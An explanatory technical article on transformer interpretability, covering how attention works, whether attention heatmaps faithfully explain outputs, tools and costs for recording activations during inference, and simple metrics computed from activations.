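# Interpretability metrics from captured activations, and attention heatmaps as explanations of model outputs

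## What a transformer computes, and what it means to explain an output

A transformer is a kind of neural network that turns a sequence of text fragments or image patches into a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini are now built on it. A transformer performs a long series of arithmetic operations on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Any number or vector it computes between input and output is called an activation, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can save all the activations.

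Researchers summarise these recordings as metrics, or draw part of them as an attention heatmap, a picture that colours each word or image region by the weight the model gave it. The heatmap looks like an explanation, and Vaswani and colleagues already mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of attention. *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models* (Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues, 2026), a review of 191 studies from 2016 to 2025, describes conflicting views on whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. The disagreement is partly about what the network does and partly about what would count as explaining it.

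### One phrase through the network

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is an interactive tool that runs the small language model GPT-2 in a web browser. For example, given the phrase "Data visualization empowers", the model predicts what comes next. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to a set of probabilities for the next piece of text.

Software first cuts the phrase into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Here there are four: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". The model then looks up each token's vector in a learned table called the embedding matrix. In the original transformer, this vector had 512 entries. These vectors don't encode the order of the tokens, so the model also needs information about each token's position, which GPT-2 provides by adding a second vector to each one.

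These four vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it. The stream has one vector per token position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

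A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries of the intermediate vector are the MLP's neuron activations. The 2017 model had 2,048 of them per position, four times the width of the residual stream. Most models also rescale the vector before each block, a step called layer normalisation.

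After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "powers" by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes it with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding, so a researcher can read off how much each component added directly to a given token's score. These terms don't show indirect effects, and a head in an early layer may matter mainly because later layers use its output.

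Choosing the next token is a separate step that often involves chance. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the token "visualize" has a probability of 73 percent at a low temperature and 22 percent at a higher one. The logits are identical in both cases, so activations can at most explain the probabilities, not the result of the draw.

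### The attention formula

An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token, called the query, the key and the value. The query at one position is compared with the keys at others, and the closeness of each match decides how much of that position's value vector the head takes. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

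Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices holding the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns exchanged, so QKᵀ is a square table of scores. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of query i and key j, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Each query and key has d entries, 64 in the original model, and dot products tend to get larger as d grows. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Very large scores would push softmax into a range where training hardly adjusts the weights. Dividing the scores by √d, here 8, brings the variance back to 1.

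For each row of scores, softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so every weight lies between 0 and 1 and the row sums to 1. Suppose the scaled scores of "powers" against the four tokens are 2, 1, 0 and 1. The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 2.7, so the attention weights are about 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. Multiplying these weights by V gives 0.53 times the value vector of "Data", plus 0.20 times that of "visualization", and so on.

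The weights are thus shares of a fixed total, so one can rise only if others fall. Even when no token matches well, a head must still distribute the full amount. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links this constraint to attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens that receive very large weights.

In a model that generates text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without this rule it could copy each answer from the position to the right. A mask enforces the rule by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before softmax, so their weights become exactly zero. In the four-token phrase, this fixes six of the sixteen weights in every head at zero. "Data" has nothing before it, so it always attends to itself with a weight of 1. The mask produces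 both patterns regardless of which tokens are relevant, so neither is evidence of relevance. Vision transformers and models that process text without generating it generally have no such mask.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues observed that a head does two separable things. Its query and key matrices, together the QK circuit, decide which positions it reads from. Its value matrix and an output matrix, together the OV circuit, decide what it takes from those positions and how that changes the residual stream. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the head's output at position i is

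Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV, summed over all positions j up to i

where xⱼ is the residual vector at position j, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and W_OV is the product of the value and output matrices. Only the weights aᵢⱼ depend on the QK circuit.

The separation has visible effects in very small models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and considered a head that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and what it copies from there raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". The copied content depends only on "keep", so the head must also raise the scores of the mistaken completions "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A heatmap would show a strong link to "keep" in all four cases, so a reader could not use it to distinguish the correct completions from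 the mistaken ones.

Attention weights come from the QK circuit alone, so they don't show how much each position contributes to a head's output. A position with a weight of 0.53 contributes almost nothing if the vector copied from it is close to zero, while one with a weight of 0.07 may contribute a good deal if its vector is long. In deeper layers, the residual vector at "em" also holds information that earlier heads brought from "Data" and "visualization", so attention to that position is not just attention to the fragment "em".

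With the attention weights fixed, though, the outputs of some models are easy to explain. Elhage and colleagues imagine running an attention-only model twice, recording the attention weights the first time and holding them fixed the second. The logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, so they are the sum of the tokens' contributions. Full-size models also have MLPs, which are non-linear too, so their logits can't be broken down this way. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work.

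### What can be recorded

The *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* documentation for TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, lists the activations that the library saves and the shape of each. "Batch" is the number of inputs processed together. The right-hand column applies the 2017 model's sizes to one four-token phrase.

| Object | Shape | Size for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
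| Residual stream | batch, position, width | 1 × 4 × 512 |
| Queries, keys and values | batch, position, head, head size | 1 × 4 × 8 × 64 |
| Attention weights | batch, head, query position, key position | 1 × 8 × 4 × 4 |
| Head outputs | batch, position, head, width | 1 × 4 × 8 × 512 |
| MLP activations | batch, position, MLP width | 1 × 4 × 2,048 |
| Output logits | batch, position, vocabulary size | 1 × 4 × about 37,000 |

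Every object in the table except the logits occurs at least once per layer. Only attention weights are indexed by two positions, so they are easy to draw as links between words. In a single layer, the phrase produces 128 attention weights and 8,192 MLP activations, and an attention heatmap leaves out all the MLP activations. Attention weights make up a larger share for longer inputs because their number grows with the square of the length, reaching a million per head at 1,000 tokens.

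### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, as when a judge sees a convincing but false account of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

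Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that testing whether an explanation helps people doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were chosen at random. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so there will always be some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

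Faithfulness still has to be measured. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition with two conditions. The importance scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model, for example by removing a word. The intervention must also produce a state of a kind that occurred in training, since otherwise the result may only show how the model reacts to strange input. This definition is testable, but it makes faithfulness relative to the chosen intervention, and ordinary language models seldom meet the second condition. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trains models specifically to meet it. For other models, researchers use a range of indirect tests, and the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that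 the results can vary across tasks and models.

### Present, used, or decisive

"Why did the model give this output?" can mean at least three questions. What information is present in the activations? What did the model use to compute the output? What would have changed the output if it had been different?

Information is present in a model's activations if an observer can recover it, for instance with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The model may not use that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports a mismatch between what probes could recover and what affected the answer in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. Huang and Chang ran the model on an image with two objects and on a copy with one object removed, then inserted the remaining object's activation from the two-object run at the same place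 in the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but the same swap did not change the answer. The model is small, the images are artificial and the swaps covered 20 image pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens in language models. It does show that a probe's success is not enough to conclude that the model relied on the information.

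A model can use a component to produce an output even if removing that component would leave the output unchanged. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one rock at a time would wrongly suggest that neither was a cause. The usual test in interpretability research has the same form. It is called ablation, in which a researcher removes or overwrites one component's activation and checks whether the output changes.

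Language models contain a related arrangement, in which "backup" heads take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs a function. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that how much the backup heads compensate varies from input to input. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was idle. Mueller is more cautious about two simultaneous causes, which nobody had demonstrated in a large language model as of 2024. Effects inside networks usually add up, so each cause leaves some trace.

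Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from its causal role, the operation it performs. If disabling a head ruins an answer, the head may have supplied the answer, or later layers may have depended on something else in its output. To tell these apart, a researcher has to state what the head supposedly does and predict which later activations should and should not change.

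Different methods answer different questions. Probes and other metrics computed from activations measure what information is present. Ablating a head or hiding a word tests how the output would have changed. Attention weights are harder to classify because they show only part of what the model used, the proportions in which a head mixed its value vectors. They do not show what those vectors contained or what later layers did with the mixture, and a single forward pass does not show what would have happened if the weights had been different.

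## How activations and attention weights are recorded during inference

Inference means running a trained model. The software reuses the memory that holds most activations almost immediately, so researchers have to copy them while the model runs. For a small model on a researcher's own machine, this takes a few lines of code. It is harder in a serving engine, a program that answers many users' requests at once, because several of the techniques that make these engines fast also interfere with recording.

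### Forward hooks

Researchers mostly run language models in PyTorch, a Python library that represents a network as nested modules. For example, a layer is a module that contains an attention block and an MLP, which are also modules. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a module finishes its computation. According to the documentation for `torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook`, the hook receives the module, its input and its output, and may return a replacement for the output, though a hook that only records values returns nothing.

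To record the residual stream after layer 12, for example, a researcher attaches a hook to that layer and runs the model on a prompt. When the layer finishes, the hook immediately copies the layer's output, a tensor (a table of numbers with any number of dimensions), because later steps may overwrite it. The hook then moves the copy from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory and stores it under the layer's name, and the forward pass continues. Afterwards, the researcher removes the hook so that it doesn't keep copying in later runs.

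Moving the copied tensors is often the slow step, because a simple hook makes the GPU wait for each transfer. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 34 to 60 percent when seven hooks were attached to every layer of three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The paper's tool, DMI, copies each tensor to a reserved area of GPU memory and transfers it in the background while the model keeps computing. This cut the overhead to between 0.4 and 6.8 percent.

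PyTorch's hooks reach only the inputs and outputs of modules. To record a value from the middle of a module, a researcher must edit the model's code or use a library that adds more places to attach hooks. The TransformerLens library used to add them by reimplementing each model. Since version 3.0, it has instead wrapped the original code from Hugging Face's Transformers library, a standard way to run open models. TransformerLens gives every architecture the same hook names, so "blocks.0.hook_in" is always the residual stream entering the first layer.

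Recording can slightly alter the output. Yu and colleagues tested hooks at different positions in the small model Qwen3-0.6B, and most left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries and keys changed the output in 16-bit arithmetic because they prevented the software from merging some operations, which affected the rounding. The difference disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Choosing what to record

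Few people need every activation, and *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that lets users list the layers, type of tensor and token positions to capture.

The best layer to record depends on the purpose, and researchers usually find it by trying several. In a small test with GPT-2, Khatri found that the first layer was the least useful for recognising toxic comments and the later ones were about equally good. The type of tensor matters more for interpretation, because the residual stream is cumulative while an MLP's output holds only what one layer added. The serving engine vLLM can save the residual stream after the last layer. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* documentation, these vectors have not gone through the final normalisation, so multiplying them directly by the unembedding matrix would not give the model's logits.

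Researchers often record activations at the last token of the prompt. In a model with a causal mask, this is the only prompt position that can attend to the whole prompt, and the model computes the first token of its answer there. Activations at the first generated token come from the next forward pass, which produces the second token, so using them to explain the first token would be a mistake.

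The engine processes the prompt in one or a few passes (prefill), then runs one pass for each new token (decoding). Recording only the prompt uses fewer resources but leaves out everything that happens during decoding. vLLM's extraction covers only prompt tokens by default, and a setting adds the generated ones.

### Why attention weights are harder to get

Attention weights take up far more space than the residual stream. The table gives sizes for a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a residual stream of width 4,096, which reads 8,192 tokens and stores each number in 2 bytes. The 33 snapshots are the original embedding and the state after each layer. The row for queries and keys assumes that every head has its own keys. The figure is smaller for the many recent models that share keys between heads.

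| Recording | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 33 snapshots | 33 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 2.2 GB |
| Queries and keys, all heads | 2 × 32 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 4.3 GB |
| Attention weights, all heads | 32 × 32 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 137 GB |
| Attention weights of the last token only | 32 × 32 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 17 MB |

As a check, Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* gives 268 MB for four layers of a model with this width and about this many tokens, or 67 MB per snapshot. "Hidden states" is the engine's name for residual-stream vectors. A single head's attention weights take 134 MB, as much as two snapshots. The model has 1,024 heads, so their weights take about 137 GB in total, more than the 80 GB of memory on the GPUs in most of these tests. Almost half of the weights are zeros created by the mask, but the rest still take 69 GB.

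The other obstacle is that fast software never stores the full set of attention weights. A GPU has a large main memory and a small, much faster memory on the chip, and moving numbers between the two takes a lot of time. A fused kernel is a GPU program that performs several operations together and keeps the intermediate results on the chip. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao and colleagues introduced a fused kernel for attention that runs two to four times as fast as the standard method. It processes the keys in blocks, updates the head's output after each block, then discards that block's scores.

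In the phrase "Data visualization empowers", the scores of "powers" against the four tokens had exponentials of about 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 2.7. If the kernel processes the tokens in blocks of two, the running total after the first block is 10.1, and "Data" accounts for 73 percent of it. The second block raises the total to 13.8, and the kernel scales down the output it has built so far to match. The final weight of "Data" is 0.53, but the kernel never writes that number to memory.

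The simplest remedy is to use the slower "eager" kernel, which produces the full attention matrix. The "attn_implementation" setting, documented on Hugging Face's *Attention backends* page, selects the kernel. The eager kernel is practical for short texts. Yu and colleagues used it to record every attention weight in Qwen3-0.6B for a 17-token prompt, about 130,000 numbers across 448 heads.

For long texts, saving the queries and keys and recomputing only the weights of interest takes less storage than saving all the weights. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM that does this for a chosen list of heads. The plug-in can also save only the last token's query, which is enough, with the keys, to recompute one row of weights per head. Many models encode position by rotating the queries and keys just before comparing them, so vectors saved before the rotation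 give wrong weights unless the analyst applies it afterwards.

A third approach changes the fused kernel itself. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) presents a version that keeps every position whose share of the running total exceeds a threshold. Shares can only shrink as the total grows, so the kernel misses no weight that ends above the threshold, and a final step removes those that have fallen below it. With a threshold of 0.25, the kernel would keep "Data" and "visualization" after the first block, then drop "visualization" in the final step because its weight is 0.20. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B and prompts of 16,000 tokens, the modified kernel reduced throughput by about 5 percent, compared with 20 percent for recomputing the weights.

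Recording only the weights above a threshold saves space but loses the small weights. A head that spread its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens would give each about 0.0001, so with a threshold of 0.01 the recording would contain nothing from that head. A heatmap drawn from such a recording can show where attention is concentrated, but tokens in the blank areas may still have received some attention.

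### Recording inside a serving engine

A serving engine processes many requests in the same forward pass and forms a new batch for every pass, a method called continuous batching. It stacks the tokens of all the requests into one tensor with a row for each token. The tensor doesn't indicate which row belongs to which user, so the recording software has to determine this from the engine's schedule.

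In the procedure Khatri gives, the software goes through the requests in the order the engine stacked them. For each one, it looks up how many tokens the engine has already processed and how many it scheduled for this pass. Suppose request A has a 20-token prompt and the engine has processed 25 of its tokens, counting both prompt and answer. Request B has a 600-token prompt, of which the engine has processed 512 tokens. Request C is new and has a 10-token prompt. If the pass takes one token from A, the remaining 88 from B and all 10 from C, the rows are as follows (positions count from zero).

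| Rows | Request | Token positions | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 25 | Generated text |
| 1 to 88 | B | 512 to 599 | End of the prompt |
| 89 to 98 | C | 0 to 9 | Whole prompt |

Row 88 corresponds to the last prompt token of request B in this pass, but in the next pass it may correspond to a token from another user's request or not exist. A mistake in mapping rows to requests attaches one user's activations to another user's text, and the values would still look normal.

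Engines also save time by recording the sequence of GPU operations in a forward pass and replaying it, a technique called CUDA graphs. The replay bypasses Python, so ordinary hooks do not run. Khatri's library therefore requires vLLM to run without CUDA graphs, which makes the engine slower. DMI, vLLM Hook v1 and OrigaMI work with CUDA graphs because they make the copying step part of the recorded sequence.

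The way vLLM handles the residual stream can also cause recording errors. Each layer ends by adding its MLP's output to the stream, and the next layer begins by normalising the result. vLLM merges these two steps to save time, so in models of the Llama family a layer returns two tensors, the MLP's output and the residual stream without that output. A hook that takes only the first tensor records the MLP's output as the residual stream. The two have the same shape, so the program gives no error. A probe trained on real residual streams would then score the wrong vectors, and a metric meant to describe everything accumulated up to a layer would describe only that layer's MLP output.

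Undercurrent adds the two tensors together and stops with an error if a layer returns output in a format it doesn't recognize. Khatri tested this by running the same tiny random models in Hugging Face and in vLLM and comparing the recordings token by token. The test required them to agree to within one part in a thousand, and failing to add the tensors would produce an error about as large as the values themselves. Anyone who writes their own hook for a serving engine can run the same comparison. Even when the code is right, small differences between engines remain, which Schmitt-Ulms mentions as a source of bugs, so it is safer to study a vLLM output by recording in vLLM than by rerunning the text elsewhere.

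### What the tools capture and what they cost

Hugging Face's library can return hidden states and attention weights itself, and PyTorch hooks can capture other tensors. The research libraries TransformerLens and NNsight offer the widest access, but they suit experiments on one model at a time better than live traffic. vLLM's built-in extraction covers only the residual stream. It builds on vLLM's support for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Some drafting models need the large model's hidden states, so vLLM already had a way to pass them on. The extraction feature uses it to send the states to a dummy drafting model, which stores them instead of drafting tokens. Cooney's plug-in *vLLM-lens* also records only the residual stream, but it works across several machines and can treat each request in a batch differently.

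The developers of vLLM-Lens timed 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, while recording one layer at every token. Their tool was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's version for vLLM and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20 percent slower than vLLM without recording. They had tuned vLLM-Lens on the cluster they used for the test, and they expected a forthcoming version of NNsight to match its speed on a single GPU.

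*DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, by DMI's developer ProjectDMX, compares DMI with vLLM's extraction. While processing prompts with Qwen3-4B, DMI recorded about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's extraction but slowed the engine less. Neither tool can record attention weights while a fused kernel is running.

| Tool | What it records | Reported cost | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks on Hugging Face models | Inputs and outputs of modules | 34–60% overhead over plain Hugging Face | Yu and colleagues |
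| NNsight | Nearly any tensor | 54–71% overhead over plain Hugging Face | Yu and colleagues |
| TransformerLens | Nearly any tensor, including attention weights | 44.8 times as slow as vLLM-Lens | Developers of vLLM-Lens |
| vLLM's extraction | Residual stream | 20–42% lower prompt throughput than plain vLLM | ProjectDMX |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | About 20% slower than plain vLLM | Developers of vLLM-Lens |
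| DMI | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, MLP activations, logits | 2–14% lower prompt throughput than plain vLLM | ProjectDMX |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Residual stream, queries and keys | A "small" slowdown in decoding | Ko and colleagues |
| Undercurrent | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | Within the noise on a laptop processor | Khatri |
| OrigaMI | Most tensors, and attention weights above a threshold | About 5% when recording attention weights | Blum and colleagues |

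Every figure comes from the developers of the tool being measured or of a competing tool, and the models, hardware and workloads differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The figures also go out of date quickly. Yu and colleagues found that the original vLLM Hook took 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce a first token, but that version did not work with CUDA graphs, and the November 2026 version does.

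The speed of the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer limits even an efficient tool. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 of DMI's hooks, including full attention weights, the overhead rose to between 575 and 726 percent. Recording only some of the requests reduced it from 692 to 56 percent in one test. Someone monitoring live traffic therefore has to choose between recording less from each request and recording fewer requests.

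### Models behind an API

All these tools need access to the forward pass. People who use a closed model through an API receive text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. They cannot record the model's residual stream, queries, keys, MLP activations or attention weights, although the provider can. NNsight can record from open models on remote computers, but only if their operators allow it.

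Users who can reach a model only through an API have no substitute for access to its activations and attention weights. Running the same text through an open model gives real activations, but from a different network with different weights. If users ask a chatbot which words it attended to, the answer is more generated text, not a reading of its attention weights. They can still remove or change parts of a prompt and see how the answer changes, which tests the influence of the input but reveals nothing about the computation in between.

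## Metrics computed directly from activations, without training anything

Recording the activations for even a short prompt yields thousands of numbers per layer, and a metric condenses them into one. Some metrics describe a single vector, for example by its length, while others count the directions in which a set of vectors spreads. All the metrics in the table below require only arithmetic, without labelled examples or a second model.

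In the table, h and g are vectors with d entries, such as the residual stream at one token in two different layers. X and Y are matrices with one row per token and with each column's average subtracted. The singular values of X, σ₁, …, σ_K, measure how far the rows spread along K perpendicular directions, where K is the smaller of the number of tokens and the number of dimensions. ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of h's entries, and ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

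| Metric | Formula | Range | Data needed | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | ‖h‖₂ = √(Σ hᵢ²) | 0 upwards | One token | Length of the vector |
| Hoyer sparsity | (√d − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√d − 1) | 0 to 1 | One token | 0 if all entries are equally large, 1 if only one is not zero |
| Top-k energy | Sum of squares of the largest k% of entries, divided by Σ hᵢ² | k% to 100% | One token | How much of the vector a few entries account for |
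| Cosine similarity between layers | h·g / (‖h‖₂ ‖g‖₂) | −1 to 1 | One token at two layers | 1 if the direction stayed the same |
| Attention entropy | −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ | 0 to ln n for n visible tokens | One row of one head | How widely the head spread its attention |
| Matrix entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, with pₖ = σₖ² / Σ σ² | 0 to ln K | A sequence or a batch | How evenly the vectors spread over directions |
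| Effective rank, singular values | exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σ σ | 1 to K | A sequence or a batch | Number of directions in use |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | exp(matrix entropy) | 1 to K | A sequence or a batch | The same, with more weight on strong directions |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA), linear form | ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F) | 0 to 1 | A batch at two layers or in two models | Whether both place the same inputs close together |

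### Measuring one vector

The vector (4, 3, 0, 0) has an L2 norm of √(16 + 9) = 5. Its absolute values add up to 7, so its Hoyer sparsity is (2 − 7/5) / (2 − 1) = 0.6. The largest of the four entries is the top 25 percent of the vector and holds 16/25, or 64 percent, of the energy. Multiplying the vector by ten raises the norm to 50 but leaves both sparsity measures unchanged, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the entries.

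A longer vector is harder for later layers to turn, because their additions are small by comparison. The extra length doesn't in itself make a prediction more confident, because of layer normalisation.

If a layer adds (0, 0, 0, 1) to the example vector, the cosine similarity between the states before and after is 0.98. Neighbouring layers usually score high because each one only adds to the stream. A layer with a high score can still matter, since a small addition can lift one token's logit above another's.

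The earlier row of weights for "powers" (0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20) has an attention entropy of 1.16, and the maximum for four tokens is ln 4, or 1.39. The exponential of 1.16 is 3.2, so the head spread its attention about as widely as if it had attended equally to 3.2 tokens. The maximum rises with the length of the text, so entropies from rows of different lengths are comparable only after dividing each by ln n, where n is the number of tokens in the row. A head that puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink also has low entropy, so low entropy doesn't always mean that a head found something relevant.

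### Measuring a set of vectors

Suppose four tokens have the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The singular values are √18 ≈ 4.24 and √2 ≈ 1.41. Their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.56 and an effective rank of 1.75. Squaring the singular values first changes the shares to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy to 0.33 and the effective rank to 1.38. Papers use the name "effective rank" for both versions.

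The two versions differ more when one direction dominates. If 100 directions each have a singular value of 1, both give an effective rank of 100. Adding one direction with a singular value of 100 reduces the first to 20 and the second to 1.1.

This may explain a contradiction between two recent studies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used plain singular values and found that the effective rank of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream was around 90 percent of its dimensions. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, used squared singular values and found that effective rank fell to its lower bound in the middle layers of all eight models they tested, including a Llama 3 model of the same size. Wang and colleagues also collected 10 million vectors and excluded those with extreme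 norms, while Chakraborty and colleagues used 100 texts. Massive activations, a few values thousands of times larger than the rest, could account for much of the difference. Effective ranks from two papers are comparable only if the formula, the sample and the treatment of outliers match.

Comparisons within one set-up are more informative. Wang and colleagues found that the outputs of attention blocks had an effective rank of about 60 percent, against about 90 percent for MLP outputs. They checked this against the model's behaviour by keeping only the strongest directions and measuring how well the model still predicted text. Recovering 99 percent of the performance lost when they removed the outputs entirely took 39 percent of the dimensions for attention outputs and 95 percent for MLP outputs. The result describes how a layer behaves over a large body of text, not on any single prediction.

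CKA compares two sets of vectors by the relative positions of the vectors within each set. If a layer rotated all four example vectors by 90 degrees, each token's cosine similarity would be 0, but the CKA would be 1 because the tokens' relative positions would not change. CKA can therefore compare models whose vectors have different widths, which cosine similarity cannot do. CKA needs many inputs. With only two, the result is 1 for any pair of layers that give the two inputs different vectors, since two points have only one possible arrangement.

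### Vector length as a sign of reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), Zhang, Ding and colleagues propose the L2 norm of the residual stream as a measure of how intensively a model is reasoning. They had models answer questions twice, once with written-out reasoning and once directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into learned directions called features, to find features that were more active when the models wrote out their reasoning.

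Across four models, the norm had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activity of these features and 0.52 to 0.67 with output entropy. Output entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, so it is high when several continuations are about equally likely. Attention entropy, averaged over all heads, did much worse. Its correlation with feature activity was between −0.51 and −0.54 in three Qwen3 models and 0.02 in Llama 3 8B, and its correlation with output entropy was only 0.23 to 0.37.

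The higher figures are less impressive than they look. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation with features across all layers, and both quantities stay fairly low for the first three quarters of the network, then climb steeply in the last quarter. Spearman's correlation, which they used, compares only rankings, so any two quantities that rise from layer to layer, including the layer number itself, will score close to 1 even if neither has anything to do with reasoning. The two quantities are also mathematically linked, because a sparse autoencoder computes feature activity by multiplying the vector by a matrix, so doubling the vector's length roughly doubles the activity.

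The norm's correlation with output entropy is harder to dismiss, because a token's output entropy is the same for every layer, so depth alone can't produce the correlation. The norm therefore carries some information about the model's uncertainty at individual tokens, though output entropy is available without recording any activations.

Zhang and colleagues also give a proof based on Pythagoras's theorem. They assume that the average vector of a reasoned answer equals that of a direct answer plus a roughly perpendicular "reasoning" component. In their measurements, these two parts had lengths of 186 and 117, and their sum was about 225 long, a fifth longer than the direct answer's vector. The difference between the squared norms of the two answers' vectors then determines the length of the added component. The total activity of the reasoning features must lie between this length and √k times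 it, where k is the number of active features. With 25 active features, the upper bound is five times the lower one. However, the proof relies heavily on the assumption that the added component represents reasoning. Any perpendicular addition lengthens a vector, including one that reflects a change of topic or language, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a token's norm can be large for reasons unrelated to their features.

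Comparing norms within a layer removes the effect of depth. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, norms were higher throughout the reasoned answers than in the direct ones, and in Qwen3-4B the gap appeared in layer after layer. But the two kinds of answer contain different words. Late-layer norms in Qwen3-8B were especially high at words such as "if", "then", "so" and "but", which are common in written-out reasoning. The norm may therefore reflect the kind of word rather than the reasoning effort. A stricter test would compare the same word in the same layer at easy and hard steps of an argument.

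The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues shrank the longest vectors in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their length while the model was answering. As a control, they shrank the same share of vectors, chosen at random, by the same factor. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when they shrank 1 percent of the vectors in each of these layers. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

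| Model and test | No change | Random vectors | Longest vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 96 | 90 | 86 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 59 | 47 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 88 | 86 | 85 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA | 50 | 49 | 48 |

Shrinking the longest vectors did more damage than shrinking random ones in both models, but in the Llama model the difference was only about one percentage point. (The control figures for the largest Qwen model appear to be in the wrong columns, since they would mean that random damage raised one score from 86 to 96 percent.) The control also isn't fully matched, because shrinking a vector to a tenth of its length removes more from a long vector than from a short one (450 from a vector of length 500, but 180 from one of length 200). Removing the same amount from random vectors would be a fairer comparison.

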